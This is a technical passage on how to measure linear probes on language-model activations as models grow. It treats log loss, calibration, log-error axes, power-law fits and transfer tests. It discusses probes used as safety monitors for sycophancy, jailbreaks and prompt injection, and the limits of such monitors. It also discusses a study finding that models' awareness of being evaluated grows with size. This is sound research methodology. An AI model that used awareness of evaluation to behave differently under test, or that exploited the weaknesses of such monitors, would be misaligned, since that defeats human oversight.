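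The ratio of the uniform code's length to the probe's description length also depends on dataset size. The uniform code uses log₂ K bits for every label. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses this ratio to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. For the small model in the invented example, the ratio is 800/430, or 1.9. With another 800 items at the same loss of 0.3 bits per item, it would rise to 1,600/670, or 2.4.

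Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss ε in place of the number of items. Their surplus description length adds up only the loss above the target:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε)

where L(n) is the expected loss after training on n items. They also count how many items the probe needs to reach the target. With ε = 0.1, layer 1 needed about 238,000 words and layer 2 about 475,000, while layer 0 never got there. With only 461 words, no layer reached the target, so both measures gave only lower bounds.

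Measures that depend on reaching a target loss bring back a cut-off, though a less harmful one than a pass mark. If small models never reach the target, they have no values on the curve across sizes. A lower target loss can exclude more models, while a higher one may be so easy to reach that the measure does not capture later improvements. It is better to show results for several targets, or the whole learning curve. A comparison of description lengths across sizes should at least use the same items, in the same order and in the same blocks.

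### Width and regularisation

A linear probe with more weights than training examples can fit almost any labels. *RAPTOR (2026)* tested six datasets at each of 28 layers and found a boundary that perfectly separated the training labels in 152 of the 168 cases. In such cases, the weights stay finite only if training penalizes large weights or stops early.

Accuracy and AUROC don't depend on the overall scale of a probe's weights, but held-out log loss does. Suppose a probe with no constant term has a margin of 3 on 95% of held-out items and a margin of −1 on the other 5%. Its log loss is 0.11 nats. If a stronger regularization penalty makes every weight a quarter as large, the loss rises to 0.41. If a weaker penalty makes every weight ten times as large, the loss rises to 0.50, although accuracy is 95% in all three cases.

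Larger models tend to have wider activations, which makes it easier for a linear probe to overfit. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 entries per activation and Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584, so a linear probe trained on 2,000 labelled examples could fit any labelling on Qwen2.5-7B but not on GPT-2. A difference in held-out loss between them might then come from overfitting rather than from what the models represent. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which probes a model with 5,376 entries per activation, the score on a control test rose from 0.39 with about 218 training cases to 0.75 with 852.

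Activation scale also changes how strongly a penalty on squared weights constrains a probe. If the activations are 200 times larger, the weights can be 200 times smaller for the same output, which makes the penalty 40,000 times weaker. Li and Subramani found differences of this size, with activations reaching about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The extreme values occur in only a few entries, so a fixed penalty would be weak on the weights for those entries and strong on the rest.

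The usual remedy for differences in scale between entries is to standardise each entry to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the training set. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) does this for its GPT-2 probes, with a fixed penalty. But standardising does not remove the effect of width. If the signal is spread evenly over all entries, doubling their number halves the weight each one needs. The sum of squared weights also halves, so the same penalty setting is effectively weaker on the wider model.

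Description length has the same weakness. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and includes no explicit penalty for complexity. Voita and Titov's first probe trains on only 0.1% of the data, or 100 items in a dataset of 100,000. With a weak penalty, this probe can make errors so confident that encoding the labels with its predictions takes more bits than encoding them without a probe.

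Voita and Titov showed that description length is stable across ten kinds of probe. At layer 0, accuracy ranked the random tags above the real ones for eight of the ten, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. However, they varied only the number and size of the probe's hidden layers, always with 950,000 labels and activations of 1,024 entries, so they did not test whether description length is stable when labels are scarce or the width of the activations changes.

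Researchers should therefore tune the penalty separately for each model, by trying a range of strengths and keeping the one with the lowest loss on validation items that are not in the test set. In the online code, they must repeat this choice for every block, using only labels already sent, since the receiver has no others. They can also run the same procedure on shuffled labels as a check. Held-out loss should then be close to the label entropy, and a loss well above it means the penalty is still too weak.

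### Confidence and wrong labels

A probe is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 90% of the labels it predicts with probability 0.9 are correct. Probe A in the first table is underconfident because it gives its chosen labels a probability of 0.90 but is almost always right.

The simplest correction multiplies all of a probe's weighted sums by one positive number, chosen to minimise the loss on held-out items. With two labels and a cut-off at 0.5, this leaves every classification unchanged. For the three probes, the best choice changes the losses as follows:

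| Probe | Log loss before | Log loss after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.122 | 0.030 |
| B | 0.028 | 0.022 |
| C | 0.148 | 0.134 |

After recalibration, nearly all of B's advantage over A disappears, so the advantage was mostly a difference in confidence. Probe C remains far worse because its mistakes lie far on the wrong side of the boundary, which rescaling cannot fix. Without recalibration, a researcher could mistake a change in the size of the weights for a better representation in the larger model.

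A probe's apparent confident mistakes may also be errors in the labels. Suppose that 2% of test labels are wrong at random and a probe gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 on every item. Its average loss is 0.14 nats. If a larger model separates the classes better and the probability rises to 0.99999, the loss gets worse, rising to 0.23 nats, because the loss on each mislabeled item rises from 6.9 to 11.5 nats. Recalibrating both probes on items with the same rate of wrong labels would lower the probability to 0.98 and the loss to 0.10 nats.

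Even with correct labels, a few extreme items make log loss noisy. Xu and colleagues bound the error in estimating usable information from a sample, assuming that log-probabilities stay between −B and B. With B = 5 nats and 10,000 items, one term of the bound, taken at 95% confidence, is already 0.24 nats. Actual errors are usually much smaller, but the bound is too loose to separate probes A and B. Their bound for linear regression also grows with the squared length of the inputs, which is proportional to width for standardised activations. An interval from resampling the test items is more useful in practice.

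### The floor of the loss

Log loss also flattens as it approaches its floor of zero. The table shows this under the two-normal model, with a perfectly calibrated probe and equally common labels:

| Separation d′ | Accuracy | Log loss (bits) | Fall in log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.84 | |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.977 | 0.087 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 0.025 | 0.06 |

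The last step lowers log loss by about a fifth as much as the first step does. For accuracy, the last improvement is about a tenth of the first, and for AUROC about a hundredth, so log loss flattens later than either. The log loss curve still looks almost flat for large models on a linear axis, but the last step is proportionally large, dividing the loss by 3.5 and the error rate by 3.7.

Wrong labels raise the lowest loss a probe can reach. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, even a perfect, calibrated probe has a loss of 0.14 bits per item, which is more than the loss in the table at a separation of 4. The description length then grows by at least 0.14 bits per item, so the uniform code is at most about seven times as long as the probe's code.

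Log loss is most informative when reported with accuracy. *ISBC* (2026) uses logistic probes to predict the topic of news articles from Qwen embeddings and from short binary codes made from those embeddings. Lengthening the codes from 16 to 32 bits narrowed the gap to the full embeddings from 5.5 to 3.5 points of balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over classes) and from 0.24 to 0.16 bits of log loss. Both gaps shrank by about a third, so the two measures support the same conclusion. If accuracy stays level across model sizes while recalibrated loss falls, the classes are probably better separated away from the decision boundary. If the loss rises while accuracy and AUROC stay the same, overconfidence or wrong labels are more likely causes than a worse representation.

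## Plotting probe error on a logarithmic scale

Researchers can also keep accuracy or AUROC as the metric but plot probe error, which is one minus the score, on a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios take equal space. A fall in error from 0.20 to 0.10 then looks as large as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. On a linear scale, the second fall would take a tenth of the space of the first. This method needs no new measurements, so readers can apply it to any published table of these scores.

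### Log error, logit and probit

Two older transforms also stretch the scale near the ceiling. For a score s between 0 and 1,

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

probit(s) = Φ⁻¹(s)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ in the two-normal model.

| Score | Error | −ln(error) | Logit | Probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.84 |
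| 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 3.89 | 2.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 4.60 | 2.33 |

The logit of a score s equals the negative log error plus ln(s). Since ln(s) is close to zero when s is near 1, the two measures almost coincide near the ceiling. They differ near chance, where a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit but only 0.22 to the negative log error. A log-error plot therefore makes early progress in small models look slight, so the logit is better for a curve that starts at 0.5.

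In the two-normal model, the probit of accuracy is d′/2 and the probit of AUROC is d′/√2, so either one gives the separation d′. Halving the error adds less to the probit as the error shrinks. Going from 0.20 to 0.10 adds 0.44, while going from 0.02 to 0.01 adds 0.27. If separation grows steadily with model size, the probit curve is a straight line, but the log-error curve bends downward, which could look like accelerating progress.

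All three transforms also magnify noise near the ceiling. A probe that makes 4 errors on 400 test items has an error of 0.01, with a 95% interval from about 0.003 to 0.025. On a log axis, that interval spans more than three halvings. A probe that makes no errors cannot be plotted on this axis, so the plot should show an upper limit instead, about 3/n for n items.

### A power law in model size

Wu and Wei use this axis to study whether model size and the number of labels predict probe error, which they define as 1 − AUROC. Their main results cover 20 base models, which haven't had the later training that turns models into assistants. The models come from five families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Gemma-4, Ministral-3 and OLMo-3) and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They trained the last-token probe and the all-layer probe on each model, using ten training-set sizes, from 32 to a million labels. The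 all-layer probe gives a text the highest of its smoothed token scores.

Public datasets could not support such a study. Wu and Wei had also tested 14 of them with a word-only classifier, and on 7 of those 14 the all-layer probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 with 32 labels. None of the 14 training sets had more than 31,623 labels. A curve on these datasets would start near the ceiling or stop before it levelled off.

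They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. The truth dataset pairs "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with the same sentence about the Marine Corps. In the sycophancy dataset, a user makes such a claim, the assistant always agrees, and the probe must tell whether the claim is false. The policy violation dataset pairs the same content with different rules. The other three pair a harmful request with a harmless counterpart, presented alone (general harm), inside text designed to make a model comply (jailbreak), or inside a document that an AI agent reads (prompt injection).

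On the truth dataset, with a million labels and the all-layer probe, error fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. Wu and Wei fitted

E(N) = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

with N in billions of parameters. Doubling the size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. If both axes are logarithmic, this relation is a straight line with a slope of −0.22. Plotted as AUROC, the same seven points bend towards 1.

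The curve fits well, with every model within 0.012 of it. But at 7 billion parameters, where the fitted error is about 0.095, a deviation of 0.012 is nearly as much as the fitted error changes when model size doubles. The scatter is large enough that the larger model had the higher error in one of the six pairs of neighbouring sizes.

It also limits what we can infer from the fit about the shape of the curve. Plotted as AUROC, the fitted power law rises at most about 0.014 above a straight line between its two ends. The seven points have deviations of up to 0.012, so they favour the power law only modestly over a straight line in AUROC. A better reason to prefer the power law is that a straight line must eventually pass 1, the maximum possible AUROC.

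An earlier paper, *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), reports a similar pattern for linear probes on CLIP, a type of model that learns from images and their captions. Among CLIP models with the same training data, probe results followed a straight line on log-log axes as models and training sets grew. As with Wu and Wei's families, the line held only within one training recipe.

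### Separating model size from the number of labels

A probe that has too few labels has not yet reached its lowest error, so Wu and Wei fitted a second law. It starts from an error of 0.5 with no labels and falls towards E(N):

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

Here D is the number of labels, and B is 3,400 for the truth dataset on Qwen2.5. The last fraction is the share of the gap between chance and the error floor that remains. The 7-billion model has 7.6 billion parameters, so 10,000 labels give D√N ≈ 27,600 and a fraction of 0.11. The predicted error is 0.095 + 0.405 × 0.11, or about 0.14.

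The gap between a small and a large model depends on the number of labels. According to the fitted law, a line through the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models on log-log axes would have a slope of −0.18 with 1,000 labels, −0.26 with 10,000 and −0.22 with a million.

This second law fits less closely than the first, with a typical deviation of 0.030 over 70 measurements and a worst of 0.115. Giving each model its own constant instead of a shared B reduces the typical deviation to 0.017. The square root is also partly a convention. When Wu and Wei let the exponent of N vary on the truth dataset, it came out at 0.51 for Qwen2.5 and 0.64 for Qwen3.5, but only 0.16 for Gemma-4 and 0.11 for Ministral-3. The last-token probe learns more gradually and needs another constant for the steepness of its curve.

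### Comparisons that depend on the axis

Rescaling the axis doesn't change how models rank on a single test. If model A has a higher AUROC than model B, it also has a lower log error and a higher logit and probit. But a claim such as "scale helps more on this task than on that one" compares two differences, and rescaling the axis can reverse which is larger. When the effect of one factor (model size) depends on another (the task), statisticians call it an interaction.

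*On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) illustrates the problem with an example from memory research. People recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and recall drops further in one experimental condition than in the other. Whether people forget faster in that condition depends on how recall probability relates to the quality of the stored information, which it measures only indirectly. Loftus draws four possible curves relating the two, all of which fit the same data. Two of them imply faster forgetting in the condition where recall drops further, one implies an equal loss of quality in both conditions, and one implies faster forgetting in the other condition.

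AUROC has the same relation to the clarity of a representation as recall probability has to the quality of a memory. Wu and Wei's own fits for Qwen2.5 show the consequence:

| Measure | General harm, 0.5 to 72 billion | Truth, 0.5 to 72 billion | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.93 to 0.99 (+0.06) | 0.83 to 0.94 (+0.11) | truth |
| Error | 0.072 to 0.009 (divided by about 8) | 0.171 to 0.058 (divided by about 3) | general harm |
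| Separation, two-normal model | 2.1 to 3.3 (+1.3) | 1.3 to 2.2 (+0.9) | general harm |

Scale appears to help more with truth when AUROC is plotted, but more with general harm when log error is plotted. Both readings are correct, so a claim that scale helps one more than the other needs to include the measure used, for example "error falls by a larger factor".

If the order of two tasks reverses as models grow, rescaling the axis for both tasks in the same way cannot undo the reversal. Loftus calls this a crossover interaction, and Wu and Wei's data contain one. On the 0.5-billion model, the fitted error is about 0.15 for sycophancy and 0.11 for prompt injection. On the 14-billion model, the probe gets below 0.05 on sycophancy with 20,000 labels but fails to reach 0.05 on prompt injection even with a million. "Scale helps more on sycophancy than on prompt injection" is therefore true on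 the AUROC, log-error, logit and probit axes. This conclusion could still be wrong if the two test sets have different ceilings, since wrong labels on one task would distort only that task's curve.

On the truth dataset with Qwen2.5-32B, the curves for the two probes also cross at about 9,100 labels. The last-token probe is better with fewer labels, and the all-layer probe is better with more. The advice to choose a probe according to the number of labels is the same whether error is plotted on a linear or logarithmic scale.

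A less obvious pattern can also rule out a rescaling when there are at least three tasks and three model sizes. The numbers below come from one of Loftus's examples, treated here as accuracies on three tasks with many possible labels.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task R | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Task Q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Task P | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The tasks rank in the same order on every model, but no rescaling of the axis can make their gains from scale equal. If one could, each rescaled score would be the sum of one amount for the task and one for the model. R scores higher on the medium model (0.70) than Q does on the large one (0.65), so R + medium would exceed Q + large. Q scores higher on the small model (0.45) than P does on the medium one (0.35), so Q + small would exceed P + medium. Adding these inequalities and cancelling Q and medium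 gives R + small > P + large. This contradicts the actual scores, which are 0.50 for R on the small model and 0.55 for P on the large one. The test cannot show which task gains most.

Loftus also cautions that sampling noise can create or hide a crossover, and that the argument assumes no true score is exactly 0 or 1. Both cautions matter for probes. If two models both score 1.00, no transform can show which is better.

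Averaging log errors across tasks can also change the order of models. Suppose one model's errors on two tasks are 0.01 and 0.20, and another's are 0.05 and 0.15. The second model has the lower average error (0.100 against 0.105), but the first has the lower average log error. The order is guaranteed to stay the same only if each model has a single score, or if researchers average the errors before taking the log.

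### Slopes in other families and tasks

Wu and Wei's other families also follow straight lines on the truth dataset, but with very different slopes.

| Family | Sizes probed | Largest size ÷ smallest | Error multiplied by, per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 12 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-4 | 4 | 6.1 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 147 | 0.86 |
| OLMo-3 | 2 | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| Ministral-3 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.93 |

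These slopes imply that error falls by 61% for Qwen3.5 and 21% for Ministral-3 over a tenfold increase in model size, so one family's slope is a poor predictor of another's.

The table also shows that some lines are fitted to very few models. OLMo-3 has only two sizes, and two points always lie on a straight line, so its line cannot be used to test the law. To see how much a slope depends on the sizes available, Wu and Wei refitted the truth data on every set of consecutive Qwen2.5 sizes. The exponent α, the negative of the slope, ranged from −0.08 to 0.57 with two sizes, from 0.10 to 0.28 with three, and from 0.17 to 0.25 with four, compared with 0.22 for all seven. The exponents for OLMo-3 (0.17) and Ministral-3 (0.10) fall within the range for Qwen2.5 over similarly narrow spans of model size, so those families may not differ from Qwen2.5. Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 have steeper slopes than any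 comparable set of Qwen2.5 models, which is better evidence of a real difference.

The law also holds on the other five tasks, where each doubling in model size multiplies the error by 0.75 to 0.89 on Qwen2.5. Policy violation fits least well, perhaps because its labels are noisier. Models deviate from the line by 0.016 on average on that task, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 on the rest. The fitted error falls with size for both kinds of probe in all 30 combinations of task and model family. That consistency is more convincing than any single slope, although the combinations share models and some share underlying facts or requests.

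### Predicting the next model

Wu and Wei tested the laws by fitting them to the smaller models of a family and predicting the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of their 72 predictions came within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% within 0.05. When they instead extended a straight line through the ordinary probe errors of the two largest models in each fit, only 54% of predictions came within 0.02.

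The comparison does not isolate the effect of the axis. The power law used every model in the fit, while the straight line used only two, so a deviation in either of those two could skew the line. Fitting both to the same models would show how much of the difference comes from the logarithm. In addition, two thirds of the predictions are for Qwen2.5, because it is the only model family with enough sizes for repeated tests.

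A tolerance of 0.02 is loose when errors are low. On general harm, the fitted error for the 72-billion-parameter model is 0.009, so a prediction of zero error would pass. On truth, the fitted errors at 32 and 72 billion parameters are 0.069 and 0.058, so a prediction of no change would also pass, ignoring scatter. Using the ratio of predicted to measured error would make the test stricter near the accuracy ceiling, where the log axis matters most.

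Whole learning curves, from 32 labels to a million, were harder to predict, and only 47% of predictions came within 0.02. When Wu and Wei used models of up to 7 billion parameters to predict results for the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models, 46% of predictions for the all-layer probe and 40% for the last-token probe came within 0.02.

The laws worked better for practical choices. In one example, they predicted that reducing the truth error to 0.13 would take 14,900 labels with the 7-billion-parameter model and 7,230 with the 14-billion-parameter model. Wu and Wei compared options by multiplying parameters by labels, which gives about 113,000 and 107,000, a narrow advantage for the larger model that the measurements confirmed. Across 45 cases in which one option's product was at least twice the other's, the laws gave the correct choice in 33. Switching to the larger model once the current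 curve had flattened was correct in 26, and two scaling formulas from language-model training were correct in 17 and 20.

The laws also worked for choosing between the two probes. When fitted to models of up to 14 billion parameters, they predicted that the probes' curves for Qwen2.5-32B would cross at 9,300 labels, close to the measured 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, using the laws to choose gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always using the all-layer probe.

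### Where the straight line may end

A power law in error never reaches zero, so it keeps AUROC below 1. But it fails for very small models, because Wu and Wei's formula for truth gives an error above 0.5 below about 4 million parameters. A probe that has learned nothing should have an error of 0.5, so the line must flatten before it reaches that level.

Wrong test labels would bend the line at the upper end of the size range, possibly too slightly to notice. Suppose true error follows the fitted law exactly and 2% of test labels are wrong at random, so that observed error could never fall below 0.02. The observed errors would be 0.184 for the 0.5-billion model, 0.111 for the 7-billion model and 0.076 for the 72-billion model. On log-log axes, the middle point would lie only 0.002 from a straight line through the other two, far less than the scatter in the real data. At a hundred times 72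 billion parameters, the observed error would be 0.041, while extending the straight line would give 0.033.

Error can therefore follow a straight line over the measured range and still have a floor that would appear only in larger models. Low measured errors are better evidence about a floor. On general harm, the fitted error falls to 0.009, so any floor there is probably not much higher than that.

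Other curves fit the ends of the truth data equally well. For each axis, the table shows where a line through the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models would be at 700 billion parameters.

| Axis on which the line is straight | Predicted error at 700 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0 |
| Probit | 0.029 |
| Logit | 0.032 |
| Log error | 0.033 |

The three transformed axes give similar predictions even at nearly ten times the largest measured model size. For forecasts this far out, replacing the AUROC axis matters much more than which transformed axis replaces it.

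Low AUROC error may not be enough for a working monitor. Wu and Wei acknowledge that the performance a safety team needs depends on the false-positive rate it can tolerate, meaning the share of harmless items it can accept being flagged. Under the two-normal model, the miss rate at a false-positive rate of 1% is Φ(2.33 − d′). As AUROC error on the truth dataset falls from 0.18 to 0.056, the miss rate falls only from 85% to 53%. The miss rate would not follow a straight line on log-log axes either, because each further unit of separation removes a growing proportion of the misses. Real scores may have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a team should measure the miss rate directly.

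Wu and Wei list further limits. Their main fits use base models, while deployed monitors usually read models that have had further training. On the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, the last-token probe on truth had lower errors at every size than on the base models, and an exponent of 0.30 compared with 0.27 for the same number of labels. They did not fit the all-layer probe or the other tasks on such models. It is also unclear what N should count for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their probe errors matched those of dense models with sizes between the active and total parameter counts, closer to the total.

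The same two researchers built all six datasets. They wrote the truth templates themselves and had Claude write the general-harm pairs. The jailbreak and prompt injection datasets reuse those pairs, and the sycophancy dataset reuses the truth statements. The results therefore need replication with independently built data, especially before anyone treats a particular slope as a property of a model family.

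### Fitting the score itself

Some researchers fit the score directly, which is simpler but more dangerous near the ceiling. Suppose AUROC rises by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in model size. Starting from 0.97, it reaches 1 when

0.97 + 0.05 × log₁₀(k) = 1

where k is the factor by which size has grown. The solution is k = 10^0.6, or about 4. Such a line would predict an impossible score for a 32-billion model if the 7-billion model scored 0.97. Wu and Wei's truth data have a similar average slope, about 0.057 per tenfold increase. The bend in their AUROC curve is where a straight line would start to go wrong.

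*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* plots a different quantity, the absolute distance between AUROC and 0.5, against the logarithm of model size for 15 models from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It describes the rise as a power law but gives only a smoothed trend line, with no fitted exponent. A rising power law in the distance from chance would also eventually predict an AUROC above the maximum of 1. For example, if AUROC were 0.60 at 1 billion parameters and 0.70 at 10 billion, the distance would have doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. At the same rate, AUROC would reach 0.90 at 100 billion parameters and pass 1 at about 210 billion.

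The absolute distance also hides the direction of a probe's ranking. The researchers built each probe from 203 prompts by taking the difference between the average activations for test-like and ordinary contexts, then scored it on 400 prompts from another dataset. An AUROC of 0.35 on the new prompts would mean that the probe ranks them the wrong way round more often than not. This axis would plot it at the same point as 0.65, so a reversal between two models would look like no change.

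Each point also shows the model's best layer, and larger models tend to have more layers to choose from. If the probes had no information and their errors were independent across layers, the best of 20 layers would typically score about 0.06 away from chance on 400 evenly split prompts, and the best of 80 about 0.08. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real difference is probably smaller. This selection effect could add slightly to an upward trend but could not produce a large one, and choosing the layer on separate prompts would remove it.

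The choice of families matters more. Llama 3.1 contributes two sizes and GPT-OSS only one, so the trend depends heavily on comparisons between families. The researchers left Qwen models out of the main analysis because their patterns looked anomalous, and cited earlier reports that Qwen had seen some benchmark data in training. In their appendix, evaluation awareness in the Qwen models does not increase with size, although they had expected it to. Contamination may explain this, but excluding a family that doesn't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is.

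## Harder tests, transfer and added noise as ways to recover hidden differences

Researchers need a new measurement to separate two models whose probes both score perfectly, because plotting the same scores on a different axis cannot do it. They can write items that are harder to classify, train a probe on one dataset and test it on another, or add noise to the activations until the probe fails.

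### Harder items

Suppose a harder test halves the separation between the classes on every model. Two models with separations of 4 and 5 drop to 2 and 2.5, and their AUROCs fall from 0.998 and 0.9998 to 0.92 and 0.96. The gap becomes easy to see on a plot, but with perfect labels it is only a little easier to detect statistically. By the formula given earlier for accuracy, detecting it takes about 810 test items per model on the easy test and 640 on the hard one. If 2% of labels are wrong at random, these requirements rise to about 2,000 and 750, because wrong labels make up a much smaller share of the errors on the hard test.

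Researchers usually make items harder by removing clues that give the label away, as in minimal pairs. To build a pair, they can take a true statement and replace only its answer with a wrong one of the same kind. In Wu and Wei's truth pairs, the wrong answer is always true of someone else, so a probe gains little by learning that certain answers tend to be false. Both halves of a pair must go into the same split, because otherwise the training set contains a near-copy of a test item with the opposite label. Researchers also train a word-only classifier as a baseline.

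Pairs can also be hard because the model doesn't know the relevant facts. A model that has never learned which branch of the military someone served in cannot represent a statement about it as true or false, however clearly it represents truth in general. Accuracy may then improve with size because larger models know more facts. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem in their own datasets by using simple statements that their models were very likely to know, such as comparisons of two numbers.

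In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) prompted the model to classify each email as spam or not, and kept only the test emails it classified correctly. If each model size has its own filter, larger models are tested on harder emails, so the test differs between sizes. Keeping only the emails that every model classifies correctly would give all sizes the same test, but could make it so easy that accuracy saturates again.

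Even a minimal pair can be easy to classify if the word that differs reveals the label. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared four sets of pairs on OLMo-2 1B, using 37 checkpoints spaced 1,000 steps apart over the first 36,000 training steps. Each probe read the average activation over all tokens of a sentence, and accuracy was averaged over the model's 16 layers.

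| Test | What differs within a pair | Accuracy from words alone | First checkpoint at 0.70 or above | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral words | "betrayed" or "greeted" | 0.86 | 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" | 0.80 | 2,000 | 0.98 |
| Compositional moral | lying "to protect" or "to humiliate" | 0.63 | 5,000 | 0.77 |
| Grammar | mainly word order and agreement | 0.59 | 6,000 | 0.77 |

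The compositional pairs are the harder version of the moral test. Both sentences in a pair use the same verb, and the label depends on the verb together with one or two other words. For example, lying to protect a brother is labeled moral, and lying to humiliate him is labeled immoral. The 200 pairs come in four constructions, which vary the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles of the people involved.

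The order of the onsets is weak evidence about the order in which the model learns these properties. The onsets follow exactly the same order as the words-alone scores, as Reblitz-Richardson points out. The cut-off of 0.70 is also 43% of the way from chance to the final score on moral words, but 74% on the compositional pairs. The compositional onset is an average over four random splits with only 80 test sentences each, and the individual splits gave onsets of 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps.

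A test with new wording gives better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three of the four constructions and tested it on the fourth, which shares almost none of the deciding words. On the fully trained model, the probe's accuracy was 0.848, compared with 0.598 for a classifier that used only the words. During training, the probe's score on this test passed 0.70 by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 0.82 by step 9,000.

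He concludes that the model works out the moral meaning from context. However, a classifier that counts words treats "humiliate" and "guilty" as unrelated, while a language model's activations can represent both as unpleasant, so a probe that detected only unpleasant words could transfer between them. Six of the eight sample pairs printed in the paper fit this explanation. Unpleasant words probably don't explain all of the transfer, though, because it was at least 0.80 for every construction, and in one of the other two pairs ("hungry" and "wealthy" strangers) the more unpleasant word is on the moral side. A probe on word vectors without context would be a stronger baseline.

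Harder items can also have less reliable labels. Giving the last loaf of bread to a wealthy stranger is labelled immoral in this dataset, but many people would disagree. Such labels may partly explain why accuracy levelled off at 0.77. Reblitz-Richardson suggests two other explanations. The small model may be limited, or the probes may lose information about how words combine because they average over tokens. He proposes repeating the test on models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to tell these two apart.

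A harder test measures a different property, so its trend does not correct the trend on the easy test. Suppose accuracy on moral words is flat across a model family while accuracy on compositional pairs rises. Larger models may be better at combining words but no better at detecting moral ones. A researcher still has to measure the separation between classes on the original items to find out whether the flat curve hides an improvement.

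### Transfer to another dataset

In a transfer test, a researcher trains a probe on one dataset and scores it, unchanged, on another with the same kind of label. Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe on each test dataset for comparison. If the probe trained on the test dataset scores well and the transferred probe does not, the information is present but the transferred probe uses the wrong features.

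They describe how this can happen with statements about cities. "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and Paris and France are closely associated. Adding "not" makes the statement false but leaves the association. A probe trained on statements without "not" may use both truth and association, and its reliance on association then pushes it toward the wrong answer on negated statements.

As a worked example, let t be the separation between true and false statements along a truth feature, and s the separation along an association feature. Association has the opposite relation to truth in negated statements. If both features have independent noise of the same size, the best linear probe for ordinary statements weights them in proportion to t and s, which gives

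separation on ordinary statements = √(t² + s²)

separation on negated statements = (t² − s²) / √(t² + s²)

If the training set contains equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, association does not help on average, and the separation is t for both kinds. The table converts the separations to AUROC.

| Model | t | s | Trained and tested on ordinary | Trained on ordinary, tested on negated | Trained on both |
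|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 3 | 0.995 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| Medium | 3 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Large | 4 | 3 | 1.000 | 0.84 | 0.998 |

The ordinary test is close to its ceiling on all three models, while the transfer test separates them clearly. An AUROC of 0.16 means the probe usually ranks a false negated statement above a true one. But transfer depends on how strong the truth feature is relative to the association. If s were 5 on the large model, the transfer AUROC would again be 0.16, even though t is twice as large as on the small model. A transfer score can therefore stay flat or fall with model size even when the larger model represents truth more clearly.

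Marks and Tegmark's results resemble the rising column. They trained probes on statements about cities or numbers in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, then averaged each probe's accuracy over their other true/false datasets. On average, probes transferred better in the two larger models. In both, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were more than 95% accurate on Spanish-to-English translations, which are very different statements. In visualisations of the 13-billion-parameter model, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated along opposite directions, as they would if the separation reflected association, but in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along a common direction.

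Another check makes plausibility an unlikely explanation. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to tell likely from unlikely text. The probe did well on translations, where true statements are also likely, but did worse than chance on some datasets where true statements tend to be unlikely.

The size of the trend is less certain, because it comes from three models in one family and partly depends on the kind of probe. Probes that used the difference between the average activations of true and false statements as their direction transferred less well than logistic regression on the 7-billion-parameter model, and about equally well on the larger models. The test sets also included miscellaneous facts collected by other researchers, which larger models are more likely to have learned.

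The training set also affects how well probes transfer. *How Much is Left?* (2026) tests probes that predict how many tokens remain in a model's answer, comparing their error on new datasets with that of always guessing the dataset's typical length. Probes trained on natural text beat this baseline on 29 of 44 combinations of model, training set and test set, compared with 2 of 28 for probes trained on artificial counting tasks. Both of those successes were transfers from counting up to counting down. A comparison across model sizes that trained probes only on counting tasks could therefore find failure at every size, even if probes trained on natural text transferred well.

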